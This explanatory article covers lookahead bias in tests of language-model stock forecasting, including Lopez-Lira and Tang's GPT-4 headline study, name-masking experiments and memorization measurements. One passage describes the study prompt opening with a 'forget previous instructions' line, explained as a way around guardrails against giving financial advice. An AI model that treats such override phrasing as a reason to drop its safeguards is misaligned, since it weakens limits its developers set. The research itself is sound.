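# Lookahead bias and Alejandro Lopez-Lira's findings on stock return prediction with language models

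## The headline study and the objection to it

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, finance researchers began giving such models news about companies and using their answers to forecast share prices. Researchers usually test a forecaster by running it on old news and comparing its forecasts with what prices did afterwards. Lookahead bias is the error that arises in such a test when the forecaster has information from after the forecast date. Language models are especially prone to it because the text they learned from may include reports of the price moves they are asked to predict.

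Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang, who teach finance at the University of Florida, posted *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023) in April 2023. They reported that ChatGPT's reading of a news headline predicts how the company's shares will move. Within a week, Brewster (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *The researchers that discovered ChatGPT can predict stock price movements* that, according to the two researchers, ChatGPT could beat the market. Their finding is narrower than that, as their procedure shows.

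### How a headline becomes a trade

Lopez-Lira and Tang collected headlines from the web for companies on the main US stock exchanges. They matched these with records from the news data vendor RavenPack, which give each story's release time and a score for how closely it concerns a given company. They kept only headlines with the top relevance score, and removed repeats and headlines that only announce that a stock has risen or fallen. The October 2025 version of the study has 159,137 observations, each pairing a headline with a company and a date. The observations cover 4,123 companies from October 2021 to May 2024, and about two thirds are press releases.

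For every observation the researchers sent GPT-4 a short prompt with the company's name and the headline, and no date or price. It told the model to forget its previous instructions, to act as a financial expert, and to judge whether the headline was good or bad for that company's stock price in the short term. The model had to answer YES for good news, NO for bad news or UNKNOWN if uncertain, and then give its reason in one sentence. (The opening line can look like an attempt to make the model forget what it learned in training. In i3 Insights' *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, an interview, Lopez-Lira explained it as a way around the guardrails that make some models refuse to give financial advice. It deletes nothing from the model.)

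One of their examples is a headline from December 2023, "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". Cigna and Humana are American health insurers, and Cigna had been pursuing a merger. When the prompt named Humana, GPT-4 answered NO, because Humana's shares might lose the premium that investors expect when a company may be bought. RavenPack's software gave the same news a favourable score of 0.65 for Humana. Perhaps it counted the buyback in Humana's favour, though the buyback was Cigna's.

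The researchers scored each answer 1 for YES, 0 for UNKNOWN and -1 for NO, and combined the scores when a company had several headlines in a day. They then built a long-short portfolio, which buys the stocks with positive scores and sells short those with negative scores, in equal amounts within each group. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. The portfolio shorts Humana, which scored -1, and leaves out stocks that scored 0.

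How much such a portfolio could really earn depends on when the news comes out. About 82% of the headlines came out overnight, meaning before 9 a.m. or after 4 p.m., when the exchanges were closed. For these, Lopez-Lira and Tang split the price move into the initial reaction, measured from the previous close to the next opening, and drift, the further move in the same direction from that opening to the close of the same day. Suppose the Cigna headline appeared on a Sunday evening. Humana's price would already have dropped by Monday's opening, too late for anyone who learned the news from the headline to sell at Friday's price. The portfolio sells Humana short at the opening and buys it back at the close, so it gains only if the shares keep falling during the day.

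### What the portfolio earned

The table below shows the long-short portfolio's results before trading costs. The intraday columns cover headlines released while the exchanges were open. For these headlines, the initial reaction period ends 15 minutes after the release, and the drift period runs from that day's close to the next day's.

| | Overnight, initial reaction | Overnight, drift | Intraday, initial reaction | Intraday, drift |
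|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which the portfolio gained | 93.3% | 58.1% | 88.8% | 54.7% |
| Average return per day | 3.06% | 0.34% | 4.44% | 0.50% |
| Sharpe ratio | none given | 2.97 | none given | 2.63 |

The 93.3% figure is the share of days on which the portfolio as a whole made money, not the share of headlines that GPT-4 judged correctly. A portfolio of many stocks can gain on most days even if the individual judgments are only somewhat better than chance. For example, a hundred independent bets of equal size, each with a 57% chance of winning, would produce more wins than losses on about 90% of days. (Real stocks do not move independently, so this is only an illustration.) Investors could not have traded on the 93.3% because it measures the initial reaction, and capturing that move would have required holding the position before the news was public. The figure is evidence that GPT-4's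 assessments of headlines largely match the market's reaction.

A trader can profit only from the drift, which averaged 34 basis points (0.34%) a day. The annualized Sharpe ratio was 2.97, which is very high for any strategy. This ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Still, these figures imply that the portfolio's return typically swung by about 1.8% from day to day, which is why it failed to gain on about 42% of days. The 2.97 is also an average over a period in which the returns fell from year to year.

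Most of the drift came from bad news. The short side earned 26 of the 34 basis points and the long side earned 8. In a regression on individual headlines, a change in GPT-4's answer from NO to YES was associated with about 32 basis points more drift, and the effect was several times larger among small stocks. Once the regression included GPT-4's score, RavenPack's sentiment score did not help predict drift.

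Lopez-Lira and Tang explain this pattern by underreaction. Some investors are slow to work out what news means, and quicker ones cannot fully correct the price, because small stocks are expensive to trade and short selling is expensive and restricted. Their breakdown by topic fits this explanation fairly well. They found no drift in the direction of GPT-4's answer after earnings reports, presumably because so many people read those reports closely. They found a drift of 26 basis points after news of share dealings by company insiders, and 22 after dividend announcements. The drift lasted about two days.

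The drift results also depended on the model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, did just as well on the initial reaction, but its Sharpe ratio for drift was only 1.66. Portfolios that followed much smaller and older models, such as GPT-2 and Google's BERT, lost money on drift.

Gawronsky (2026), in *CCFinance*, applied a version of the overnight design to public web archives and found an average loss of about 10 basis points a day, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 25 to a gain of 4. This is weak evidence against the GPT-4 result, because Gawronsky had only 996 articles, from two Indian publishers, and used a statistical classifier that works on numerical representations of the text instead of GPT-4. Lopez-Lira and Tang tried a similar classifier on their own, much larger sample, and it earned 11 basis points a day.

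### Trading costs

Before trading costs, the overnight portfolio would have returned about 700% over the 32 months. Lopez-Lira and Tang then subtracted a fixed cost for each round trip, which is a purchase and the later sale (or, for a short position, a sale and the later purchase). The cumulative return was still over 300% at 5 basis points per round trip and over 100% at 10, but the strategy lost money at 20.

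The fall is that steep because the portfolio replaces nearly all its holdings every day on both the long and the short side, a turnover of about 190%. A cost of 10 basis points a round trip takes roughly 19 basis points a day out of an average gain of 34. At 20 basis points, the daily cost is about 38, more than the entire gain. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day raised the Sharpe ratio only slightly, from 1.29 to 1.34 at a cost of 10 basis points.

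Whether a cost of 10 basis points is realistic depends on who trades and in which stocks. A large fund buying a small company's shares pushes up the price it pays, and this price impact is part of its cost. Excluding the smallest companies and stocks priced at $5 or less reduced the cumulative return before costs from about 700% to a little over 300%. Lopez-Lira told i3 Insights that price impact would make the strategy very hard for institutions to run, but that small private investors have almost none. He also expected the basic strategy to stop working very soon, if it had not already. The study is therefore much better evidence that GPT-4 can interpret news than that anyone could have made large profits from the strategy.

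### From working paper to publication

The first version of the paper covered about 40,000 headlines from October 2021 to December 2022, according to the Miami Herald. Later versions added 17 months and roughly quadrupled the number of headlines, and the trading results weakened. i3 Insights described an earlier version in which the strategy remained profitable at trading costs of 25 basis points, but in the current version costs of 20 basis points make it unprofitable. The strategy did worse in the added months, which probably explains part of the difference.

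The study has since passed peer review. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists it in volume 184 (2026) of the Journal of Financial Economics, a leading journal in the field. By Tang's count, readers have downloaded the working paper more than 80,000 times.

### How a model can have seen the answer

On July 28, 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million loan from the US government to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day its shares traded up by about 318%, and the press wrote about the episode for months. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, used it to show what a model can retain. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model whose knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) is December 2023. The prompt gave Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, but no headline, and asked whether the stock had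 gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

The prompt contained no news to interpret, so that near-certainty can only have come from training. The model had very likely been trained on both the announcement and the later stories about the surge, and had learned to connect them. If a researcher shows the same model the headline about Kodak's loan and it answers "good news", the researcher may record a successful forecast. But the answer doesn't show whether the model inferred that a large government loan helps a struggling company or drew on the surge in its training data. In a test on thousands of old headlines, answers that draw on known outcomes inflate the measured returns. A trader who uses the model on this morning's news can't expect the same returns, because the training data doesn't include what happens next.

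(The Kodak headline that Gao and colleagues reproduce is not an ideal specimen, since it already mentions that the stock had tripled. Lopez-Lira and Tang excluded headlines of that type. The query without a headline does not have this problem.)

Finance had a simpler form of lookahead bias long before language models. A database may record a company's profit for March using a correction published in August, so a test of trading in April uses a number nobody had then. A researcher can find and fix this mistake in the input by checking the dates. With a language model, the bias remains even when every headline has the right date, because the later information is in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) summarizes the argument of Ludwig and colleagues, who conclude that a model is fit for prediction only if its training data exclude the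 test period. Researchers can rarely verify this because developers seldom disclose what they trained on.

The objection therefore applies directly to pre-cutoff tests, which use news from before the model's knowledge cutoff. Gao and colleagues reran the headline exercise on such news to look for the bias. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, removed company names from the headlines to see how returns would change. Lopez-Lira has since become a prominent critic of pre-cutoff tests through his work on what models memorize.

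His own study with Tang, by contrast, was designed to test GPT-4 on headlines from after its training cutoff. They used gpt-4-0314, a version fixed on March 14, 2023, with a stated cutoff of September 2021, and their sample begins in October 2021. Lookahead bias could explain the main result only if text from after the stated cutoff had entered GPT-4's training. OpenAI could conceivably have added such text until March 2023, but it did not update this version afterwards, so the model cannot have been trained on later headlines. Its answer about Humana, for example, concerned an event nine months after the model was fixed. One side comparison uses Meta's Llama 2, whose September 2022 cutoff falls within the sample period, and they warn that its results may be too good.

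## Experiments that hide the company's name

Using only news published after the model's training cutoff, as Lopez-Lira and Tang did, avoids lookahead bias but leaves a short history to test on. In 2023 the model behind ChatGPT had a stated cutoff of September 2021, so such a test could cover less than two years of trading. Glasserman and Lin, both at Columbia University, wanted to use older headlines as well. They masked these headlines by removing the company's name and other identifying details before the model read them. If the model cannot tell which company a headline is about, it should not be able to use what it learned about that company's shares. They could also measure the bias by comparing the returns from original and masked headlines.

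### Lookahead bias and the distraction effect

Glasserman and Lin give the example of the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. Suppose Google's earnings that quarter were poor. A model trained on reports of those earnings may call the headline bad news, which is lookahead bias. A model that learned only that Google did well in 2019 overall may call it good news, and a trade based on that answer would lose money. Glasserman and Lin call this second error the distraction effect, in which general knowledge of a company changes the model's reading of a headline. With Google's name masked, both models should call the headline neutral.

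Their definition of lookahead bias covers only specific knowledge of what happened immediately after the news. Every other effect of the name counts as distraction, including the effect of knowing about events months later. Lookahead bias in this sense can only raise the measured returns, and only in pre-cutoff tests, whereas distraction can raise or lower them. Distraction can also persist after the cutoff, because the model still has general knowledge of the company. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar measure that needs no share prices. It takes the score a model gives a text when the prompt names the company and subtracts the score it gives when the prompt does not.

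### Returns with and without the name

Glasserman and Lin ran GPT-3.5 with Lopez-Lira and Tang's prompt on two collections of headlines. They scraped 129,431 headlines from the web, covering 6,723 companies of all sizes. Another 181,908 came from Thomson Reuters and covered 678 members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The pre-cutoff period ran from January 2015 to September 2021 and the post-cutoff period from October 2021 to December 2022.

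A program searched each headline for the company's name, shortened forms of it and abbreviations such as "IBM", and replaced them with "Blahblahblah". It did the same for up to 20 products and services per company, taken from a Google database, because a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it. The program changed about 78% of the scraped headlines and 99% of the Reuters ones. The rest did not mention the company directly, and the researchers left them unchanged.

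They then built long-short portfolios from GPT-3.5's answers, trading at the next opening or closing price, so the returns reflect the later drift in prices and exclude most of the initial reaction. The table gives the average daily return in basis points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if masking made no real difference.

| | Original headlines | Masked headlines | p-value |
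|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-cutoff, scraped | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Pre-cutoff, Reuters | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Post-cutoff, scraped | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Post-cutoff, Reuters | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

(The paper's text gives the pre-cutoff Reuters gap as 4.37 basis points, but that figure comes from subtracting the standard deviations of the returns. The averages differ by 3.10.)

In the pre-cutoff tests, trading on the masked headlines earned more than trading on the originals in both collections, although Glasserman and Lin had expected lookahead bias to favour the originals. In a regression of returns on GPT-3.5's scores, the advantage was significant for the Reuters headlines but not for the scraped ones, so the evidence is mainly about large companies.

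These results don't refute Lopez-Lira and Tang. Their main sample is post-cutoff, and in that period trading on the original headlines made money before costs in both collections. But this support is modest. Given how much the daily returns varied, the scraped average is about two standard errors above zero and the Reuters average only about 1.3. Both are also well below the 34 basis points a day that the GPT-4 strategy earned on overnight news. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because Glasserman and Lin used an older model, different headlines and a simpler strategy with no relevance filter. They ignored trading costs because they used the portfolios only to measure bias.

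### How much lookahead bias the returns could conceal

Glasserman and Lin concluded that distraction hurt GPT-3.5 more than lookahead bias helped it. If the masking worked, that follows from their definitions. But the comparison measures only the sum of the two effects, so it doesn't show that lookahead bias was small. On the Reuters headlines, naming the company lowered the pre-cutoff return by 3.10 basis points a day. Lookahead bias could have added 1 basis point while distraction subtracted 4.1, or added 20 while distraction subtracted 23.1.

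The post-cutoff gap reflects only distraction, so subtracting it from the pre-cutoff gap would isolate lookahead bias if distraction were the same in both periods. The result is about 3 basis points a day for Reuters, with a margin of error of about 7 either way, and about -11 for the scraped headlines. Lookahead bias can only raise returns, so the negative result means that either distraction changed between the periods or 314 trading days are too few to measure it.

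One of their examples shows how hard the two effects are to separate. When GPT-3.5 read that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, it answered that this was bad news for Allergan. With Allergan's name masked, it answered that the news was good. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15%. Glasserman and Lin suggest that GPT-3.5 may have learned of the collapse in training. If so, information from the future did enter the test, but it lowered the return and so counts as distraction. (GPT-3.5's stated reason was that the deal might bring debt and integration problems. Those are usually the buyer's worries, so it may simply have confused the two companies.)

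Their breakdown of individual Reuters headlines suggests a more mundane explanation. Before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 answered YES or NO to about 33% of the original headlines and 26% of the masked ones. When it gave one of these answers only because it saw the name, it was right about as often as it was wrong, with an average gain of 141 basis points and an average loss of 138. Such trades add almost nothing to the total profit but spread it over more positions, which would lower the average return by a little under a quarter, about the size of the gap in the table. This can't be the whole explanation, because after the cutoff such answers were right more often than wrong and the masked portfolio still earned more.

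The even split between right and wrong answers is some evidence that GPT-3.5 seldom recalled the next day's price move. Later models may recall much more. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted Kodak's surge with near certainty without being given any headline.

The masking was also fairly light. One headline about Microsoft still said that the game "Halo Infinite" would not debut with the new Blahblahblah, and many readers could identify the company from that. Glasserman and Lin reported no test of whether GPT-3.5 could still identify the companies. If it could, the returns from masked headlines may contain lookahead bias too.

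### Entity neutering and the conditions for valid masking

Engelberg and co-authors (2025) designed a more thorough method, which they call entity neutering. One language model replaces names, dates and other identifying details, and another then tries to identify the company. If it succeeds, the first model rewords the text to remove telltale phrases, and the masking and testing are repeated.

They report that on more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies in the neutered text no more often than chance. Among the unidentified articles, a model found the same sentiment in the original and neutered versions more than 90% of the time, and the two versions predicted returns about equally well. These results are the best argument for masking, which can apparently hide the company while keeping most of the meaning.

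*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) sets two conditions for valid masking. The first, future-invariance, requires the model to give the same answer to the masked text as an otherwise identical model trained only on text from before the forecast date. The second, detectable skill, requires the model to forecast from masked text better than a baseline such as guessing. If it does not, the model may be unable to forecast, or the masking may have removed the information needed to do so.

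Researchers can rarely check future-invariance directly, because the otherwise identical model they need seldom exists. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, to name the companies behind neutered text. The text came from headlines and from chief executives' opening statements on earnings calls, where managers discuss results with investors. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right.

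| Neutered text | Pre-cutoff | Post-cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls of Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% | not tested |
| Earnings calls of large companies | 65.77% | not tested |
| Earnings calls of small companies | 30.90% | not tested |
| A month's headlines about one company | 21.13% | 28.57% |
| A single headline, largest tenth of companies | 7.53% | 6.94% |
| Random guess for the single headline | 1.41% | 7.14% |

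The earnings calls are strong evidence that even careful masking can fail on long documents. In one case, GPT-4o correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen and dated the call to the first quarter of 2018. The researchers describe the text as generic, but it mentioned a retail division, design centres, a large order of mostly new products and a change in tax laws.

Single headlines contain far fewer clues. GPT-4o's accuracy of 7.53% before the cutoff is over five times the chance rate, but always guessing the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.01%. Its accuracy did not fall much after the cutoff, but the chance rate rose because the sample had only 14 companies, down from 71. The comparison with chance is therefore weak evidence about memory.

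### Recognizing a company and remembering its returns

Naming the company correctly is not, by itself, evidence that a model remembers the text, let alone what the shares did next. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues grouped headlines by month, GPT-4o named the company at least as often for headlines from after its training cutoff as for earlier ones. It could not have learned the later headlines in training, so it must have inferred the company from the text and general knowledge. (There were only 133 post-cutoff groups, so the increase may be due to chance or a different mix of companies.) These results suggest that Lopez-Lira and colleagues go too far in holding that a correct identification proves that future-invariance fails. They are right that a failed identification proves nothing, since the model may still use later knowledge in ways the test does not detect.

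To recall a particular price move, a model needs the date as well as the company's name. GPT-4o named Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, but it placed only 2% of Meta's calls and 1.4% of Microsoft's in the right quarter, compared with 93% of Apple's. It therefore probably could not recall how the market reacted to most of the Meta and Microsoft calls. Recognizing the company could still distort a model's answer, even without the date. For example, a model that recognizes Nvidia may read any news about it more favourably because the company later became successful.

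Lopez-Lira and colleagues also removed more of the text by having GPT-4o rewrite each headline as one sentence about its likely economic effect, then masking that sentence. A headline about Amazon launching the Kindle in Mexico became a statement that a firm might gain revenue from new consumers. GPT-4o forecast the direction of seven large technology stocks from such sentences with 51% to 58% accuracy before the cutoff. It still identified Apple 46% of the time, but Nvidia only 0.6% of the time.

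They say the model could often identify the industry as well, with 62% accuracy for consumer companies against a chance rate of 20%. But its accuracy was below 20% for technology, health care and manufacturing, which suggests that it often guessed "consumer" regardless of the text.

### What masking removes besides the name

Masking can also remove information that a forecaster could legitimately use. News of 10,000 layoffs may signal deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but sensible cost-cutting at a profitable technology company. After masking, both become the same sentence about an unnamed firm and an unspecified number of employees. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, measures the loss on text from after the model's training cutoff, where lookahead bias should play no part.

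In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini used 2,488 earnings call transcripts to estimate the risk that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. With the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation rise in the model's score was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher probability of a downgrade. The figure was 4.9 points after entity neutering and 4.7 after a simpler method that replaced names and numbers with placeholders. Original headlines also tracked share returns better than masked ones, though the difference was modest when the researchers tested each version separately.

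This is the opposite of Glasserman and Lin's result for Reuters headlines. Both findings can be right, because Wu and colleagues used newer models and also hid numbers, places and people. General knowledge of a company may mislead one model and help another, and hiding the numbers often removes the news itself.

Their results bear on another claim by Engelberg and co-authors, that the difference in return predictability between original and neutered text is an upper bound on lookahead bias. If masking also removes useful information, the difference overstates the bias, and the bound is valid but loose. But the bound can fail if distraction lowers returns. Suppose lookahead bias adds 7 basis points a day and distraction subtracts 10. Returns are then 3 basis points lower with the original text than with the masked text, so the supposed upper bound is −3, below the true bias of 7. The bound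 also fails if the model can still identify the company from the masked text and use what it remembers.

How often a model can still identify the company depends on the model. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name the company in 67% of transcripts with simple placeholders but in only 9% after neutering. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a larger model, could identify the company in neutered text much more often. This is probably because Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to mask the text and to test it, and a larger model may identify companies that a small one can't.

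### Tests on newer models

Models seem to identify masked companies mostly from the words in a text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave ten leading models masked price histories of large Chinese companies, with no news. None named the right stock more than 3.0% of the time, or more than 10.2% with five guesses. In a separate check, one model that could see the ticker symbol called a stock a defensive blue chip and recommended buying more of it. When the researchers masked the tickers but kept the same numbers, the model declined to trade in all 25 trials, so its recommendation had come from the name. Masked prices cannot replace masked news in a test of whether a model can interpret news.

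The latest commercial models can usually identify a company from news text that hides its name. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* reports a test with 400 masked collections of news and data about S&P 500 companies from the third quarter of 2025. The researchers removed names, people, dates and price moves but kept figures such as earnings and revenue. The commercial models had to choose among four companies of similar size from the same sector, and they picked the right one 62% to 74% of the time. Guessing based only on how much news each company usually gets would be right 28% of the time.

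Restoring the names made almost no difference to the forecasts. For the model that recognized companies most often, the rank correlation between its readings and the day's share price moves was 0.026 with masked news and 0.029 with the names shown. This could equally mean that neither lookahead bias nor distraction matters much for this model, or that the masking changed little because the model already recognized most of the companies. The models may also have learned from text about the test period, since the news ran from January to July 2026 and the developers released the models that October without disclosing their training data.

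## What models have memorized and why it undermines historical tests

Masking changes the text, not the model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues doubt that any such remedy can make a test valid if it uses data from before the model's training cutoff. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Lopez-Lira's fullest statement of the case, they argue on theoretical grounds that a model's pre-cutoff forecasts cannot reveal its skill, and they measure how much economic data GPT-4o has memorized.

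### The non-identification argument

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model would have forecast share prices in June 2015. The researcher needs A(t), the answer of a model trained only on text from before the forecast date t. Usually nobody has trained that model, so the researcher instead observes A(all), the answer of a model trained on text up to a later cutoff, including reports of what happened after June 2015.

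If A(all) is correct, the model may have inferred the answer from the headline, in which case A(t) would also have been correct. But it may instead have recalled the outcome, in which case A(t) could have been right or wrong. A wrong answer is no more informative, because the model may be a poor forecaster or may be imitating what people believed at the time. Statisticians call a quantity non-identified when the observable data, however much there is, are consistent with more than one value of it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that A(t) is non-identified and that instructing the model to ignore later events doesn't change this. Further training to make the model "forget" those events doesn't either, unless someone can inspect the parameters and confirm that the information is gone.

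They conclude that the observed answers provide "zero information" about A(t). This conclusion is so strong because they assume nothing about how A(all) and A(t) are related, but in practice some assumptions are reasonable. For example, a model's training data probably doesn't include a report of a small company's stock price the day after it announced a routine dividend in 2013, so A(all) and A(t) probably agree in that case. The proof is better read as showing that researchers who run pre-cutoff tests need separate evidence about what the model has memorized and whether it uses it, because accuracy alone can't show skill.

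The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate the article as optimistic, while a model trained on text about the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative. A portfolio that shorted housing stocks because of the negative rating would have done well in the crash, so the model would wrongly appear skilled at reading news.

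As a rule of thumb, they suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Extracting names, dates and reported figures is usually safe, but scoring sentiment is not. Listing the risks mentioned in a 2007 earnings call is also unsafe, because later events showed which risks mattered.

### What GPT-4o can recall

To measure memorization directly, the researchers gave GPT-4o the name of a stock index or economic statistic and a date, and asked for the value. The pre-cutoff questions covered January 1990 to September 2023, and the post-cutoff questions ran to February 2025. They also showed it about nine front-page Wall Street Journal headlines from a single day and asked when they appeared.

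| Test of GPT-4o | Pre-cutoff | Post-cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, direction of the day's move correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| The same with the two previous closes supplied, average error | 0.50% | 0.64% |
| The same with the two previous closes supplied, direction correct | 80.8% | 54.4% |
| US unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
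| Front-page headlines, month and year correct | 90.4% | 20.7% |

The jump in error from 0.61% to 16.87% partly reflects a rising market. GPT-4o's information stopped in 2023, so its post-cutoff answers were almost all too low. The direction of the index's daily moves is better evidence of memorization. When GPT-4o was given the two previous closes, its average error was similar before and after the cutoff, because the last close is already a good estimate of the next one. But it got the direction right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and only slightly more than half the time after it. Nobody forecasts the daily direction of the S&P 500 with 80% accuracy, so the difference must come from memory.

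The headline test matters because Lopez-Lira and Tang left the date out of their prompt. Omitting the date may not stop a model from recalling a price, because GPT-4o could often work out the date from the news itself, and it named the exact day 47% of the time. However, a single company headline offers fewer clues than a front page.

GPT-4o recalls individual share prices much better for large companies than for small ones. The researchers sampled 50 stocks a year from each of five size groups and asked the model for month-end prices. For 2014 to 2023, its average error was 3.16% for the largest companies and 15.24% for the smallest. It got the direction of the monthly move right 79.5% of the time for the largest companies and 48.6% for the smallest, which is no better than chance.

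This pattern counts against memory as the source of the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found. If recalled prices produced the drift, it should be strongest in large companies, but it was strongest in small stocks. Their main sample is post-cutoff anyway, but the point also applies to tests that repeat the exercise on older news. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may remember one famous day without remembering month-end prices. For example, Kodak was a small company when its shares surged, and Llama-3.3-70B was still almost certain of the direction.

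Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that a failed recall test is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized the data, since another prompt might bring out more. Supplying the two previous month-end prices raised directional accuracy for the smallest companies to about 73%. But accuracy was just as high after the cutoff, when there was nothing to recall, so the improvement probably came from the supplied prices rather than hidden memory.

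(The model did surprisingly badly on some famous stocks. Its average error was 0.37% for Meta but 36% for Apple. The researchers point to Apple's longer history. Stock splits are another likely cause, because they leave two versions of every old price in circulation, and Meta had never split its shares.)

Recall also varies between models. Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available Meta model, had an average error of 2.03% on the S&P 500 and got the direction right 60.6% of the time.

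The researchers also report memorization in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model, which some researchers use to predict returns. They took embeddings of unfinished sentences that named a statistic and a date, and fitted a regression on the past five years to predict the missing value. Predicted and actual inflation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.33 when the prediction was a five-year average. This is much weaker evidence of memorization than the models' answers to direct questions. Embeddings of the date alone did almost as well, and because inflation and unemployment change slowly, a method that treats neighbouring months as similar will predict them well without any memory. For GDP growth, which changes sharply from quarter to quarter, the embeddings had no predictive value.

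### Telling the model to ignore later data

Sarkar and Vafa (2024) had already found, in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, that telling a model not to use what it learned about later events works only in part. They gave Llama 2 extracts from 1,000 earnings calls held between September and November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. Even when they instructed it to consider only information available at the time of the call, the term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist then, appeared in 6.8% of its answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction.

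In a second test, Llama 2 picked the winners of very close US House elections 70% to 80% of the time. The COVID-19 result is clearer evidence of lookahead bias, because a candidate's biography may contain real clues about who will win a close race, while no 2019 earnings call could have contained the name of the disease.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o, telling it to ignore information after December 2010. They asked for the first estimate of US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and checked whether the model's answer fell on the correct side of 2.5%. They report that it did 97.6% of the time before the artificial cutoff and 98.0% of the time after it, compared with 40% after the model's real cutoff.

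The 98.0% comes from only one of three versions of the test. In that version the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question, stated that the model's knowledge ended in December 2010. Nothing told the model to leave out what it knew about later years. When the user's question also asked it to restrict itself to knowledge up to the end of 2010, GPT-4o gave no figure for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and it was right on 9 of the 13 it answered. With the request in the user's question alone, it declined 32 of 50. An explicit request therefore changed its behaviour a good deal, although the answers it still gave may have drawn on memory. The 40% comparison is also fragile, since it rests on six quarters at most. (Two right out of five gives 40%, and no score out of six does.)

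An experiment in their appendix is better evidence that instructions fail. The researchers asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's close on a given day and told it to use only knowledge from before that day. It still got the direction right 69.6% of the time, down from 80.6% without the instruction. For dates after its real knowledge cutoff, its accuracy was 42.2%. When the researchers instead set an artificial cutoff at the end of 2015, it got the direction right 97.3% of the time for 2009 to 2015 and 98.1% of the time for the later years it was supposed to ignore.

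### Why a small post-cutoff sample is a poor check

Many studies report their main result on pre-cutoff data and then show that accuracy is similar in a short post-cutoff sample. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this similarity is not reassuring, because a small sample will usually fail to reveal even a large difference.

Suppose a model is right 58% of the time before its cutoff but only 52% when it can't recall anything. With 100 post-cutoff forecasts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A standard test would detect the drop only about a quarter of the time. The model would score 58% or better on those forecasts by luck about one time in seven. Detecting the drop four times out of five would take roughly 550 independent forecasts, and more in practice, because stocks tend to move together on the same day.

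They advise making the post-cutoff sample the main analysis if it is large enough to be informative, and otherwise not treating it as reassurance. Lopez-Lira and Tang's study of GPT-4 follows this advice. The memorization paper's own post-cutoff results for economic statistics use very few observations, and the researchers present them as descriptive only.

### Does recall affect forecasts from headlines?

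A model may have memorized a price and still not use it when it judges a headline. In an appendix, Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's two previous closes and asked about the next one. For dates before the cutoff, it got the direction right 80.8% of the time when asked what the close was, but only 48.5% of the time when asked to forecast it. Forecasts that are right about half the time would not have made a historical test look good, even if, as they could reply, the forecasts did not reveal everything the model had memorized.

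Gao and colleagues developed a test for whether recall affects forecasts. In the first version, from December 2025, they estimated how likely it was that a headline had been in the model's training data. A language model assigns a probability to each word in a text, given the words before it, and these probabilities are usually higher if it was trained on the text. Their measure, Lookahead Propensity, averaged the probabilities of the least expected fifth of a headline's words, because common words such as "the" are easy to predict in any text. They reasoned that reports of an event and its aftermath tend to enter the training data together, so if forecasts are better for familiar headlines, the model is probably drawing on what it read about the aftermath.

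This measure was indirect. In a benchmark test of the underlying method, a text from the training data scored higher than one from outside it only 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. A headline may also seem familiar just because it is routine. In the June 2026 revision, Gao and colleagues redefined Lookahead Propensity as the model's apparent recall of the outcome. (A conference listing from May 2026, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), still describes the original measure.)

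The new version uses the same headline-free query that revealed Llama-3.3-70B's memory of Kodak. Lookahead Propensity is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down", so it is close to 1 when the model answers "up" or "down" and close to 0 when it answers "unknown". It averaged 0.41 across 91,357 pre-cutoff observations based on Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023.

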